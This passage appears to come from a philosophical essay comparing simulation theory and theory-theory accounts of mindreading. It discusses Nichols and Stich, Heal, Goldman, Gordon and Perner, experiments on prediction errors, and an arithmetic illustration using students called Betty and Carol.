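Finding exceptions to the default is the harder part of the task, and the default does not help a mindreader do it. Psychologists often test mindreading with a story about a boy called Maxi, who leaves his chocolate in a blue cupboard. While he is out, his mother moves it to a green one. Most people over the age of four or five say that Maxi will look in the blue cupboard. But Apperly (2025) points out that Maxi could reasonably expect to find it in the green one, for instance if he knew that his mother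 preferred to keep food there. People agree on the answer because the story is carefully written so that only one possibility occurs to them.

Ruth's situation is less straightforward because a neighbour may have sent Owen a message about the shop, or the owner may have warned regular customers a month ago. She has to decide which of these possibilities to take seriously. The model includes a mechanism for detecting discrepant beliefs, but that alone does not explain how the mechanism selects them from everything Owen might believe. The default makes the search manageable, since Ruth has to find only the exceptions, but every difference she misses becomes an egocentric error.

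### Using errors to tell simulation from information

Nichols and Stich decide which parts of the model involve simulation by looking at where people predict well and where they go wrong. They take accurate prediction as evidence of simulation, and systematic error as evidence that people are relying on stored information. As Goldman had argued, a simulator can predict the effects of a mental process without knowing anything about it, provided that the process works the same way in her as in the person she is simulating. Someone who relies on stored information, however, will go wrong wherever that information is mistaken or missing.

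One example of accurate prediction involves a well-known puzzle about probability. Linda is 31, single, outspoken and very bright, and as a student she cared deeply about discrimination and social justice. Most people judge it more probable that she is a bank teller active in the feminist movement than that she is a bank teller. This is a mistake, because every feminist bank teller is a bank teller. Stich and Nichols found in informal trials that observers are good at predicting it. The observers probably don't all have a theory of reasoning that includes this mistake. More likely, they find the wrong answer tempting themselves and expect others to find it tempting too.

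As an example of systematic error, Stich and Nichols cite a study by George Loewenstein and Daniel Adler. Participants examined an engraved mug, imagined that they owned it, and said how little they would accept for it. Shortly afterwards, they received a mug just like it and could sell it back, but they wanted more money than they had predicted. Each participant was predicting her own decision a short time later, so the error can hardly be due to a difference between two people's minds. Stich and Nichols think the participants relied on a folk psychology that doesn't include the fact that owning an object makes people value it more.

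In Nichols and Stich's model, mindreaders use their own inference mechanism to predict what others will infer, and they generally do this well. They rely on information to work out what others want, and they make some striking mistakes in doing so.

The test depends on what Stich and Nichols called cognitive penetrability. In *Varieties of Off-Line Simulation*, they and their colleagues call an ability cognitively penetrable if a person's knowledge or ignorance of the subject matter affects how well she exercises it. Mistakes in a textbook spoil an engineer's calculations but not her wind-tunnel tests. Similarly, ignorance of psychology should spoil people's predictions if they use a theory, but not if they use simulation.

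Nichols and colleagues tried to design an experiment in which mindreaders would have both the right pretend inputs and decision-making systems like the target's, so that any systematic error would count against simulation.

Nichols and Stich started from a finding by the psychologist Ellen Langer, who sold one-dollar tickets for a football pool in an insurance office and later offered to buy them back. People who had chosen their own ticket wanted $8.67 for it on average, while those who were given no choice wanted $1.96. When Nichols and Stich described this study to students, the students predicted no significant difference. Goldman and Paul Harris replied that the students had probably used the wrong pretend inputs, because they had heard about both groups within a minute or two, whereas each of Langer's buyers experienced only one condition and then waited several days.

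Nichols and colleagues first showed that the delay was unnecessary. They offered 30 people entry in a lottery with a $30 prize as a reward for judging whether 15 sentences were grammatical. Half were handed a ticket, and half picked one of three. After the task, which took about five minutes, the experimenter asked what price they would accept for the ticket. Those who had picked their own wanted $6.29 on average, and the others wanted $1.60.

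Next, the researchers made two videotapes of an actor going through the same procedure. The tapes differed only in the first two minutes, when he either chose his ticket or was handed one. The first version was shown to 38 observers and the second to 39, and both groups predicted the price he would ask. The average prediction was $7.82 when he had chosen his ticket and $9.37 when he hadn't. Some uncooperative observers had given absurdly high figures. Once the researchers discarded every prediction above $15, the averages were $4.62 when he had chosen and $3.47 when he hadn't. Neither difference was statistically significant.

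The observers came from the same population as the ticket-holders, so their decision-making systems were probably similar. They had also watched the actor throughout, and all those interviewed afterwards remembered whether he had chosen his ticket. Nichols and colleagues concluded that the observers were using an incomplete theory. The result is good evidence that people underestimate the effect of choice, but weaker evidence that they miss it altogether. After the high figures were removed, the observers predicted a difference of $1.15 in the right direction, about a quarter of the real one. With fewer than 40 people in each group, the study could easily have missed a small effect.

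The same observers also predicted which sentences the actor would call grammatical, and were right 84 per cent of the time. They could do this as Harris had described, by judging each sentence for themselves. So people watching a single tape did well at a task they could easily simulate and badly at one that depended on an unfamiliar fact about decisions. This contrast fits the test well, but 84 per cent is not an outstanding score, because the researchers had chosen sentences that were clearly right or clearly wrong.

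### How far can we trust the test?

In 1997 Stich and Nichols gave up the claim that simulation is immune to false beliefs, after Jane Heal argued against it. In one of their examples, someone predicts whether a devout Catholic will take a job in a hospital that performs abortions. She wrongly believes that all devout Catholics expect to go to hell if they work in such a hospital. This belief, a false difference assumption in the terms used here, gives her the wrong pretend inputs, so her prediction fails even though her decision-making system works perfectly. False beliefs can also interfere at other points. A mindreader who is furious because she wrongly thinks that someone has erased her files may reason differently from the calm target she is simulating.

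Neither Heal nor Stich and Nichols thought that this kind of interference explained the lottery results, and it is hard to see what false belief the observers could all have shared. A more serious difficulty is that real beliefs and desires may trigger mental processes that pretend ones do not. Heal, who restricts simulation to rational thought, explained the errors this way. Stich and Nichols rejected her appeal to rationality but accepted the underlying idea, and said that only experiments could show which processes respond to pretend inputs. Perhaps we value a mug more when we own it, but not when we only imagine owning it. People who simulated the owner's decision would then get the price wrong even if they used no theory. Systematic error is therefore evidence against successful simulation, but it is not enough to show that people were using stored information.

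The test also gives mixed results for inference, which the model treats as the best case for simulation. In experiments by Lee Ross and his colleagues, participants received test results indicating that they were unusually good or bad at some task. About an hour later they learned that the results were bogus, but their beliefs about their own ability persisted. Stich and Nichols reported that when they described this experiment to students, most failed to predict the outcome. These reports are anecdotal, but they suggest that people mispredict some changes of belief, just as they mispredict some prices.

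Saxe (2005), in *Against Simulation*, draws a much broader conclusion from such errors. She argues that children and adults use an intuitive theory of the mind, comparable to naive physics, to predict inferences as well as decisions and actions. The Linda case counts against so general a claim, since people seem to predict that mistake without having a theory of it. A more reasonable conclusion is that people simulate some inferences and not others, and that accuracy and error are better evidence of how people make particular predictions than of how whole mechanisms work.

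### Carruthers's review, and the comparison with Goldman

The philosopher Peter Carruthers, reviewing *Mindreading*, called the chapter on other minds "an outstanding achievement". He thought that its model explained the evidence significantly better than rivals based on theory alone, innate modules, simulation or an assumption of rationality, and that it deserved to become the main focus of research. Most of his criticisms were of the chapter in which Nichols and Stich propose separate mechanisms for knowing one's own mind. He thought that chapter depended too much on a few experiments that nobody had replicated.

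One of his criticisms does bear on the default. Carruthers complains that Nichols and Stich fail to distinguish the millions of beliefs a person has stored from the few that are active at any moment. He doesn't think this undermines their account of other minds, but it makes it hard to believe that Ruth literally copies all her beliefs into a workspace whenever she thinks about Owen. The model is more plausible if she consults her own beliefs as she needs them, except where she has detected a difference.

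Carruthers's praise is not evidence about which of the two hybrids is better. He listed Goldman's view among the "exclusively simulation-based accounts". That label was unfair even to Goldman's 1989 view, and Goldman did not publish *Simulating Minds* until 2006. The two hybrids agree on more than the label suggests. Goldman had reprinted several times a diagram of off-line simulation that Stich and Nichols drew in 1992, in which one box generates the pretend inputs. In 1997, Stich and Nichols observed that simulation theorists had explained very little about how this box works, and that on any plausible account it must rely heavily on the mindreader's beliefs about the target.

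On Goldman's account, most of Mira's knowledge of how Leo differs from her enters at this point. She needs more of it during the simulation, so that she stops calculating where he would stop, and may use it again afterwards. Nichols and Stich place the knowledge in the mechanisms that detect perceptions, desires and discrepant beliefs. These mechanisms determine what goes into the Possible World Box and which goal the planner works on. Ruth's own inference mechanism and planner then work from those inputs. None of the detection mechanisms is designed to detect that another person reasons or plans less well than she does. If Ruth had to predict Leo's next move, she too would need to know where he stops calculating, but the model doesn't specify where that knowledge would enter.

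## Which differences can be handled by changing the pretend inputs?

Ruth allowed for Owen's ignorance by changing one belief in her description of his world and then reasoning as usual. Mira couldn't allow for Leo's weakness at chess in the same way, because she also had to stop calculating where he would stop. Whether new pretend inputs are enough depends on how the target differs from the simulator, and we can sort the differences into four kinds:

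1. The target has other beliefs or desires. Owen believes that the shop is open.
2. The target processes the same beliefs and desires in another way. Leo looks fewer moves ahead than Mira.
3. Something affects the target's mind without giving him a reason for anything. Leo may play badly because he slept for only three hours.
4. The target has states for which the simulator has no counterpart. Someone blind from birth cannot recreate a sighted friend's visual experience.

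### Three students and their sums

In *Computer Modeling and the Fate of Folk Psychology* (2002), the philosopher John Barker imagines predicting how three students will answer a maths test. Alice is good at maths, Betty always divides when she should multiply, and Carol thinks the word "five" means 9. To see how these differences matter, we can add some figures and a teacher who makes the predictions.

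The teacher asks for twelve times four. She works out the answer herself and correctly predicts that Alice will say 48. She then asks for five times four. If she works this out as she understands it, she will predict that Carol will say 20, but Carol says 36. The teacher can correct her prediction by pretending that the question is nine times four, because her own multiplication then gives 36.

Asked for twelve times four, Betty says 3. She and the teacher start from the same numbers, so the teacher has no false input to replace. The teacher could still get 3 by multiplying if she pretended that Betty takes "four" to mean a quarter, but she would choose a quarter only because she already knew that Betty divides. This pretence also fails for addition. For twelve plus four, the teacher would predict twelve and a quarter, but Betty would say 16. The correction for Carol still works for addition,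 because Carol thinks that five plus four is 13. To predict Betty reliably, the teacher has to change the process and divide where she would normally multiply.

It isn't always obvious which kind of difference we are dealing with. Perhaps Betty divides because she thinks "times" means "divided by". In that case she has a false belief about a word, as Carol does, and the teacher can treat it as an input. The teacher can find out by asking Betty for the floor area of a room twelve metres long and four metres wide. She will say 48 if she has only misunderstood the word, and 3 if she uses the wrong method.

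A formula can separate the two sources of error. It is offered purely as an illustration, and none of the philosophers discussed here uses it. Let T be the target and S the simulator. Let x be the input that T really starts from, and x' the pretend input that S uses instead. Then f_T(x) is T's answer, f_S(x') is S's prediction, and the error is the difference between them:

> f_T(x) − f_S(x') = [f_T(x) − f_S(x)] + [f_S(x) − f_S(x')]

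The first bracket, the process mismatch, is how far apart the two minds' results are when both start from the true input. The second, the input error, is how much the simulator's result changes when she starts from the pretend input instead of the true one. The table gives both for the teacher's uncorrected predictions and adds a fourth student, Dan, who thinks "five" means 20 and divides when he should multiply.

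| Student | Question | Answer | Prediction | Process mismatch | Input error |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Alice | twelve times four | 48 | 48 | 0 | 0 |
| Betty | twelve times four | 3 | 48 | −45 | 0 |
| Carol | five times four | 36 | 20 | 0 | 16 |
| Dan | five times two | 10 | 10 | −30 | 30 |

The teacher is right about Dan by luck, because his two mistakes cancel out. Suppose she learns what he means by "five" but not that he divides. She corrects the input, multiplies 20 by 2, and predicts 40, so a true difference assumption has made her prediction worse.

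The formula subtracts one answer from another, so it doesn't apply directly to a choice such as whether to take a pawn. We can still ask whether Mira would have made Leo's choice if she had started from his beliefs. The sizes of the two parts also depend on the order of comparison. If we asked what Dan would have said about the teacher's numbers, each part would come to 7.5 rather than 30. The order used here suits simulation better because the simulator can run only her own process, and the second bracket is the part of the error she can remove by correcting her inputs.

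### When only beliefs differ

Carol is an easy case because she differs from the teacher in only one belief. Sven is also an easy case, because we can predict his conclusion about Maria and pasta by drawing it ourselves. Perner (1994), in *The Necessity and Impossibility of Simulation*, calls this content simulation, because the simulator's thoughts have the same content as the target's. Perner considers it virtually necessary for predicting most real-life reasoning, since people can't state the rules they reason by.

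Even here, the simulator has to supply more than the content. If we imagine that there are chocolates on the top shelf, the imagined scene doesn't determine whether we are simulating someone who knows this, someone who wrongly believes it, or someone who is only pretending. Perner argues that simulation cannot settle this, because we have to decide it before we start simulating.

Perner supports this with an experiment on 30 children aged about five. In the story, John puts chocolates on the top shelf and goes out, and someone moves them to the bottom shelf. When asked where John would say the chocolates were, 70 per cent answered correctly. But only 33 per cent realised that John would say "yes" if someone asked whether he knew where they were. Thirteen children got only the first question right, and two got only the second right. Perner concludes that the children weren't simulating John,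 because a child who imagined being him should have found both questions about equally easy. Wrong pretend inputs can't explain the wrong answers to the second question, since the children who got the first question right had evidently given John the right belief.

Gordon suggested that the children's own knowledge of John's mistake had influenced their answers. Perner replied that worries about certainty should then affect older children more, but the younger ones made the error. This answers the idea that the children thought John himself had doubts. It is less convincing against the possibility that they simply failed to quarantine their own knowledge, which we would expect to be more common in younger children.

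Short and Riggs (2016), in *Defending simulation theory against the argument from error*, describe how such a failure might happen. In an experiment by Ted Ruffman, a child and a doll watch someone take a sweet from a dish of red and green ones and put it in a bag. Only the child knows that the sweet is green. When asked what colour the doll thinks it is, four-year-olds tend to say red, although the doll has no reason to guess red over green. Saxe took this as evidence that children apply the false rule that people who don't know something get it wrong. Short and Riggs suggest that the child rightly blocks her own knowledge that the sweet is green, but that this also stops her from answering "green", which leaves only red. If so, she has the right input but goes wrong in processing it. Both explanations fit the result, so we can't tell from it whether the children were simulating.

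### Matching the target's reasoning

Short and Riggs hold that a simulator can adjust the inputs, the processing or the outputs. Barker had already written a program, ProtoThinker, that adjusts its processing. It converses in simple English and predicts what people believe, though not what they want or do. In the version modelled on simulation theory, it reasons from another person's beliefs with the same inference rules it applies to its own, and keeps those conclusions separate from its own.

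In one of Barker's examples, the user tells the program that Brown believes Smith is a banker, that Brown believes every banker is rich, and that Brown is intelligent. The user then asks whether Brown believes Smith is not poor. The program takes Brown's two beliefs as premises and sets its reasoning to a high level. It derives that every banker is wealthy and that no banker is poor, applies these conclusions to Smith, and answers yes.

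If the user doesn't tell the program that Brown is intelligent, it does less reasoning and stops before it reaches "not poor". It then replies that it cannot tell whether Brown believes this. It would still answer yes if asked whether Brown believes that Smith is wealthy, because that conclusion takes less work. The runs with and without the information about Brown's intelligence start from the same beliefs about Smith and bankers, and differ only in how far the program follows them.

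More reasoning does not always lead to a more definite prediction. Barker's next character, Green, is intelligent and shares Brown's two beliefs, but he also believes that Smith is not wealthy. The program derives a contradiction and makes no prediction about whether Green believes that Smith is not poor. Barker argues that if Green had reasoned that far, he would probably have noticed the conflict and changed one of his beliefs, and the program cannot determine which one.

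Mira needs an adjustment of this sort for Leo. Stich and Nichols report Heal's related suggestion that a decision may depend on how long someone searches his memory. A simulator who stops searching sooner than the target may never reach the consideration that changed the target's mind. Short and Riggs add that people sometimes reason quickly and intuitively and sometimes slowly and carefully, so a simulator who reflects at leisure may mispredict someone who answered at once. In all these cases, the simulator can come closer to the target by adjusting her effort, if she knows how much effort he makes.

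But changing how hard the teacher tries won't turn her 48 into Betty's 3. Someone who put less effort into multiplying might give up or guess, but they wouldn't systematically divide. ProtoThinker's adjustment makes it draw more or fewer conclusions by the same rules, whereas Betty follows a different rule. The teacher can copy Betty only because she happens to know how to divide.

Barker also built a version modelled on theory-theory, which was better suited to people like Betty. He first tried to give it stored principles about what people believe, but it could not apply the more complicated ones without reproducing the person's inferences, so he eventually gave its mindreading module a complete copy of the program's inference rules. This version used hundreds of times as much computing power as the simulation version. Barker counted that in favour of simulation, though he wanted to see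 other designs tried. The advantage of the copy is that a programmer could alter it to divide instead of multiply without changing the program's own arithmetic. Barker notes that such changes could also make the module wildly wrong about how the program itself thinks, and argues that a simulator runs no comparable risk with other humans.

### Causes that are not reasons

Suppose Leo takes a hay-fever tablet before the game and it makes him drowsy. If he knows about this effect, he may decide not to drive home. Mira can predict that decision by adding his belief about the tablet to her pretend inputs. But the tablet may also cause him to overlook a threat to his queen, whether or not he has any beliefs about it. Mira can't reproduce this effect by pretending she has taken a tablet, because pretending won't make her drowsy.

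She could take a tablet herself, as Nichols could take Stich's drug, but that would change her real state, not a pretend input. She could also simulate Leo as usual and then correct the output, making her prediction less favourable to him because she knows what such tablets do. If she knows that drowsiness makes him look less far ahead, she can instead reduce her own effort. Every method except the first requires her to know something about the tablet that she could not learn by imagining Leo's reasons.

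Heal uses this distinction to set the limits of simulation. In a passage that Stich and Nichols quote, she says that simulation theorists should confidently claim only cases that meet three conditions. The simulator starts from states with content, such as the belief that the tablet causes drowsiness, and ends with another state with content, such as the decision not to drive. The content of the final state must also be "rationally or intelligibly linked" to that of the starting states. Leo's decision about driving meets all three conditions, but his oversight on the board does not.

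The restriction follows from Heal's view of what simulation is for. Heal (1994), in *Simulation vs. Theory Theory*, argues that our ability to think about other people's thoughts extends our ability to think about the subjects of those thoughts. We may have a general theory that beliefs and desires lead to action. But to work out what someone with three particular beliefs and one particular desire will do, we have to entertain those thoughts ourselves and see where they lead. She thinks nobody has shown that people have a theory detailed enough to do this. Heal (2003), in *Simulation, Theory and Content*, therefore treats simulation as central to predicting the contents of other people's states, but finds its relevance to anything else much less clear.

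Heal (2003), in *Simulation and Cognitive Penetrability*, also used the restriction to explain the errors that Stich and Nichols had cited against simulation, such as the mispriced mugs. According to Heal, owning a mug doesn't make it a better mug, so the stronger desire to keep it has no rational connection with owning it, and we shouldn't expect simulation to reproduce that desire. She used "rational" more broadly than in logic or probability theory, and counted people's short cuts, analogies and habits of thought as rational enough because people have to think quickly about complicated matters.

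Stich and Nichols replied that Heal used "rational" so loosely that it could be made to fit any result. Mr Tees, who narrowly missed his flight, has no better reason to be upset than Mr Crane, since neither could have done anything about it. His extra distress seems no more rational than asking more for a lottery ticket because one picked it oneself, yet people predict only the distress. People can also predict that others will misjudge the probabilities about Linda the bank teller, but not that they will go on believing test results they know to be bogus. Stich and Nichols suspected that Heal was calling a response rational whenever people could predict it. If so, her restriction to rational responses does not explain why people fail to predict other responses.

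This is a strong objection to Heal's explanation of the errors. It is weaker against her claims about drugs and fatigue, because drowsiness is not a conclusion Leo draws from anything, however loosely we use "rational".

Stich and Nichols kept the restriction but dropped the appeal to rationality, leaving experiments to determine which mechanisms respond to pretend inputs. Philosophers may not be able to predict which ones do. Perner observes that his heart beats faster when he imagines a seedy-looking character following him down a dark alley. Imagined danger can evidently cause fear, even though imagining a tablet doesn't cause drowsiness.

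They also suggested studying people whose decision-making is damaged. If these people made bizarre decisions but predicted other people's decisions normally, they would probably be using a separate theory for their predictions. If their predictions failed in the same ways as their decisions, that would be evidence that one mechanism produces both.

This amendment reveals a third source of error, which the formula leaves out. The formula assumes that the simulator's mind treats a pretend input exactly as it would treat a real one. If it doesn't, we need a separate symbol, g_S, for what her mind does off-line, and a third bracket:

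> f_T(x) − g_S(x') = [f_T(x) − f_S(x)] + [f_S(x) − g_S(x)] + [g_S(x) − g_S(x')]

The middle bracket measures the difference between really being in a state and pretending to be in it. The participants who mispriced their mugs were making predictions about themselves and knew what the mug was like, so the other two brackets should be small. If they were simulating, most of their error falls in the middle bracket, and better pretend inputs would not have removed it.

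Short and Riggs explain a famous failure of prediction along these lines. In Stanley Milgram's experiment on obedience, 26 of 40 participants followed instructions to give what they thought were electric shocks, up to the highest level. None of the fourteen psychology students who had read a detailed description of the procedure expected more than 3 per cent of people to go that far. Short and Riggs think the students left out the tendency to conform because they were calm and nobody was giving them orders. Research on bogus test results gives this account some support, since people who watched those sessions through a one-way mirror also went on believing in the participants' supposed abilities after learning that the results were false. However, Milgram's hidden observers were astonished even though they watched his sessions, so watching evidently did not put them under the pressure that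 the participants felt.

### Thoughts the simulator cannot have

In *Rethinking Co-cognition*, Nichols and Stich (1998) describe a simulator who has nothing to use as a pretend input. Jack is an atheist who knows almost nothing about Pam's New Age religion. He learns that Pam believes a hostile "bekong" is trying to undermine Sam's "Clear", and that Sam's "kong" has been "debinating" him from it. Jack has no idea whether she also believes that Sam will lose his Clear.

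He then learns more of Pam's beliefs. One is that hostile bekongs always succeed against a person whom nobody debinates, and others imply that Sam's kong can no longer debinate him. Jack can now work out that Pam expects Sam to lose his Clear. Nichols and Stich say that he does this without being able to think what Pam thinks, since her sentences are nonsense to him. Heal answered that he still grasps their logical form. That much seems right, because Jack knows what "unless" and "no longer" mean, and he uses his own powers of inference to draw Pam's conclusion from her premises, even though he can't say what the premises are about.

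Nichols and Stich therefore removed the logical words as well. Cam belongs to another sect, whose language has two connectives, "blip" and "blap", that Jack doesn't understand. Jack learns only that when members have believed something of the form "p blip q" for more than three days, they also come to believe "blap q". If Cam has believed something of the form "p blip q" for weeks, Jack can predict that Cam also believes "blap q". Jack applies the rule using his own reasoning, but he reasons about Cam's sentences, not from Cam's premises.

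Process mismatch and input error can't be separated here. Cam's belief is the true input x, and Jack cannot take it as an input even in pretence, so f_S(x) is undefined, and so are both brackets. We can still compare his prediction with what Cam comes to believe, and it may be perfectly accurate. The same problem arises if Jack uses a stand-in, for instance by treating Pam's "kong" as a guardian angel. If he then gets her next belief wrong, we can't say how much of the error is due to a poor stand-in and how much to a difference in how they reason, because there is no answer he would have reached from the belief itself.

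Nichols and Stich agree with Heal that such cases are unusual, and that mindreaders would typically fail if they couldn't think about the same things as the people whose minds they read. A missing counterpart also matters only when the prediction depends on it. A woman blind from birth can use a driver's belief that the light is red as a pretend input and predict that he will stop. But to predict whether he will think two shades of red clash, she has to rely on what sighted people have told her.

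## Can one correct for a difference without using a theory?

Someone who pretends to be Dennett's suspension bridge has to rely on her beliefs about bridges, which may be wrong. In an example from the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, she believes that no bridge can hold more than its own weight, so when she imagines a three-ton elephant walking onto a two-ton bridge, she imagines the bridge collapsing. Her belief is false, since a plank across a stream can carry a person several times its weight. But she won't discover this by imagining, because the bridge she imagines behaves as she thinks bridges do.

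Heal and Goldman accepted that simulating a bridge is theory-driven, but replied that simulating a person can be process-driven if the simulator starts from states relevantly like the target's and the same kind of process operates in both. They thereby concede that we need a theory to simulate anything unlike ourselves, and some people are unlike us in the relevant ways. Betty resembles her teacher in most respects, but she divides where the teacher multiplies. To predict Betty's sums, the teacher has to know what Betty does at that step, just as an engineer has to know what a cable does under load. The teacher may need no such knowledge to predict whether Betty will take an umbrella. A single prediction can therefore be process-driven at most steps and theory-driven at one or two, and the simulator needs more theory as the target becomes less like the simulator. The simulator also gets no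 warning when Goldman's conditions fail, because the teacher multiplies just as easily for Betty as for Alice and gets 48 both times.

### Does a simulator assume that other people are like her?

In 1999 the philosopher Frank Jackson used the reply against simulation theory. If simulation works because people are alike, he argued, then people who simulate someone else must assume that the other person is like them. They presumably derive this from a general principle, such as that human beings are psychologically similar, and that principle is a piece of theory.

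In *Mindreading and Tacit Knowledge*, Robins discusses a version that Martin Davies and Tony Stone called the Me-You Principle. Roughly, if my mental life would be a certain way in some situation, another person's would be the same in that situation, other things being equal. Goldman, Heal and others have accepted the principle as background. They think it gives the mindreader a reason to simulate but plays no part in the simulation itself.

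They may not have needed to concede even this. The Stanford Encyclopedia points out that salt dissolves in water because of its molecular structure, though it has no knowledge of chemistry. Similarly, a simulation can succeed because two people are alike, whether or not the simulator believes they are.

Someone might object that she would then have no right to trust the result. Deonna and Nanay, in *Simulation vs. Theory-Theory: A Plea for an Epistemological Turn*, suggest an answer based on reliabilism, the view that a belief is justified if a reliable process produced it. On this view, a person who sees a tree can be justified in believing it is there without a theory of vision. Deonna and Nanay admit that imagination isn't generally reliable, since someone who imagines what her grandchild will look like will probably get it wrong. But imagining being in another person's situation may be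 a reliable guide to his state of mind if the two minds are similar enough. Philosophers who think that justification always requires some theory will not accept this answer, so for them Jackson's objection stands.

The answer works for uncorrected simulation but doesn't extend to corrections. A simulator can benefit from a similarity she knows nothing about, because she doesn't have to do anything about it, but to allow for a difference she has to change something. Unless something leads the teacher to divide when she thinks about Betty, she will keep multiplying and get the wrong answer. Jackson was probably wrong that every simulator needs a theory of human similarity, but it is much less clear that simulators can do without a theory of human differences.

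### Gordon's actor

Robert Gordon rejects the account of simulation that makes Jackson's principle seem necessary. On that account, a simulator notices what she would think or feel in the other person's place and infers that he thinks or feels the same. This is the argument from analogy, which John Stuart Mill used to explain how we know that other people have minds, and it does seem to need a premise about similarity.

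In Gordon's account, a simulator re-centres her imagination on the other person and transforms herself into him, as an actor becomes a character. To understand Mr Tees, who missed his flight by five minutes, she imagines being Mr Tees at the airport, rather than being there herself with her own plans and temperament. She makes no inference from herself to him, so within the simulation she has no need to ask whether he is like her.

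She can also find out what he believes without introspection. Gordon takes the method from the philosopher Gareth Evans, who observed that we usually answer the question "Do I believe that Manchester is bigger than Sheffield?" by considering whether Manchester is bigger than Sheffield. Gordon calls this an ascent routine, and his simulator uses it in character. Suppose Tom believes that Fido is a dog and that all dogs enjoy watching television. Someone simulating Tom asks whether Fido enjoys watching television, concludes from Tom's point of view that Fido does, and reports that Tom believes Fido does. As *Simulation Theory With or Without Introspection* explains, Goldman thinks simulators need mental concepts both to set up a simulation and to use its result, while Gordon thinks they need them for neither step.

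In his 2025 paper in the *Journal for the Philosophy of Language, Mind and the Arts*, Gordon proposes that the brain uses its own planning system to interpret other people. Normally the system works from facts and goals to an action. To interpret someone else, it works backwards from the action to the facts and goals that could have produced it. Gordon argues that it starts with the inputs it uses for our own actions and keeps them until something shows that they need changing. Suppose we see a man step aside to avoid a puddle. If the system started from nothing, it would lose the useful information that there is a puddle in his path and that puddles are worth avoiding. But if it never changed its inputs, it couldn't allow for differences between him and us.

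He calls this agent-neutral coding. The brain registers that there is a puddle without marking this as a fact for us or for the man, so it has nothing to transfer from one person to the other. Gordon uses this idea in *Simulation, Predictive Coding, and the Shared World* to reject the claim that people assume strangers share their preferences. In his view, people have just done nothing to change the inputs. This is the same answer to Jackson as in the salt example, with a mechanism added.

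Gordon then explains how we make corrections. Suppose the man is absorbed in his phone and walks straight into the puddle. We can make sense of this by removing the puddle from the facts that guide our simulation of him. Gordon calls this decoupling. It is enough to represent ignorance, but to represent a false belief we must also add something untrue. If someone has secretly moved a woman's treasure, we decouple the fact that it has moved and add the "as if" fact that it is still where she left it.

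Other corrections are for differences in position. A bear that terrifies the person it is approaching may not frighten someone watching from a distance. The watcher doesn't have to conclude that the other person is more timid than she is, because she can imagine standing where he is. Gordon extends the idea to social positions, such as waiter and diner or doctor and patient.

These corrections take little effort, and the simulator can make many of them without thinking about the target's mind at all, just by changing which facts count or where she imagines standing. But they help little when two people process the same facts differently. Knowing where Betty is sitting and which facts she has missed won't help the teacher predict that she will divide.

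Rebecca Saxe, who favours theory-theory, told Gordon that she agrees with him about the default. She thinks we explain most everyday actions by citing facts, and that explanations in terms of mental states are "exceptions, corrections". Gordon replies that agent-neutral coding follows naturally if we reuse our own planning system, whereas a theory-theorist has to add it to her theory. That may be a reason to prefer his account of the default, but if Saxe is right about the corrections, people need a theory in exactly the cases where the default fails.

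### What tells the actor which changes to make?

The choice between candidates A and B is a good test of Gordon's view, because two people may agree on the facts and still vote differently. Suppose the mindreader, Hana, prefers A and is trying to predict how her acquaintance Victor will vote. In the Stanford Encyclopedia's account, Hana tries to "get behind" what Victor says and does, as an actor gets behind a role, until she is imagining a different person in the voting booth.

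But the actress who plays Lady Macbeth has a script with everything the character says, and a director who can correct her performance. Hana has only a few clues, and she has to decide which matter. Suppose Victor brings his lunch to work in old jam jars. Hana can imagine doing the same because she was short of money, hated waste, or disliked the canteen. If Victor is short of money, he may vote for the candidate who promises lower taxes. If he hates waste, he may prefer the one who promises better recycling. If he dislikes the canteen, she can't infer anything about his vote from his lunch. Like Mira puzzling over Leo's last move, Hana can't tell by simulation alone which explanation is right.

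Gordon mentions several possible sources of correction, including the context, the simulator's own inner responses to what she sees, and a comparison of her prediction with what the target did. The comparison seems the most promising, because a simulator can notice that she was wrong without having a theory. If Hana expects Victor to join his colleagues at a restaurant and he stays at home, she knows that she needs to change something, but not what, since he may be saving money or may simply dislike restaurants. She also can't wait for her prediction about the election to fail before she corrects it.

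She could try out possible changes until one fits everything she has seen. To do this efficiently, she has to start with the more likely ones, which requires some information about Victor or about people in general. Gordon leaves this part of the process open. He says his argument doesn't depend on any particular account of how the brain makes corrections, and he concentrates on where the process starts.

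He does argue that people make adjustments by impersonating others rather than by theorising about them. As evidence he cites a study in which the amygdala, a brain region involved in emotion, was active when participants predicted the responses of a hypothetical person whose emotional disposition differed from their own. The finding may help explain how people make an adjustment, but it doesn't explain how they choose one. Because the person was hypothetical, the participants didn't have to discover his disposition from clues, whereas Hana must discover Victor's that way.

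Hana could avoid impersonating Victor if she believed that people who bring their lunch in jam jars vote for B. Impersonation would still be useful, though, if something unexpected happened, such as B turning out to have evaded tax. She might not be able to predict what Victor would do from her generalisation, but she could still imagine his reaction. She would be using her own mind to work out the consequences of a difference that she had learned about in some other way.

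### Narrow and wide senses of "theory"

Whether Hana needs a theory to learn about the difference depends partly on what "theory" means. Goldman uses the word narrowly. He writes that theory-theorists credit people with "information about causal generalizations" (quoted in Davies 1994, *The Mental Simulation Debate*). Davies recommends the wider use adopted by Stich and Nichols, which counts any body of information about psychological states as a theory. Stich and Nichols warned that a simulation theorist gains nothing by refuting only the narrow version. People might know no psychological laws and still predict one another from a large stock of information.

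The wide sense has its own risk, because simulation itself might turn out to be a theory. Suppose Hana's decision process takes her from beliefs and desires to decisions by regular steps. Someone deriving the same decisions from a psychological theory might go through corresponding steps. On some accounts of tacit knowledge, this match would be enough to show that Hana tacitly knows the theory. The dispute between simulation and theory would then be illusory, and Heal thinks this is harder to prevent than Davies suggests.

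Davies's answer depends on what the simulator's thoughts are about. Robins explains it with an example from Davies's later work with Stone. Yvonne believes that A or B is true, and that B is false. Vincent adopts these premises in imagination and concludes that A is true. He follows a rule of logic, which is not about minds. He uses psychological information only when he turns Yvonne's beliefs into premises of his own and when he attributes his conclusion to her.

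Robins objects that this won't work for decisions, because Vincent must keep track of which states are beliefs and which are desires. If Yvonne believes that it is sunny, she will go to the zoo, but if she only wants it to be sunny, she may stay at home. Robins concludes that simulation always involves tacit psychological theory, but this doesn't follow. Yvonne also has to keep her beliefs and desires apart when she decides what to do, and she can do so without classifying them, because they affect her decision differently. Vincent's pretend beliefs and desires can differ in the same way in how they affect his simulated decision, so he needn't classify them either. The objection is stronger when applied to the start of the simulation, when Vincent has to decide whether to give himself the belief or the desire.

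Davies's answer therefore works for the simulation itself, but not for many of the corrections. "B is false" is about the world, whereas "Victor cares more about taxes than I do" and "Leo looks only two moves ahead" are about minds. A simulator who relies on difference assumptions like the last two is using psychological information, even if she works out everything else by simulation. Gordon's decoupled puddle may be an exception, since we can remove a fact from a simulation without describing the target's state of mind.

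### Generalisations, memories and habits

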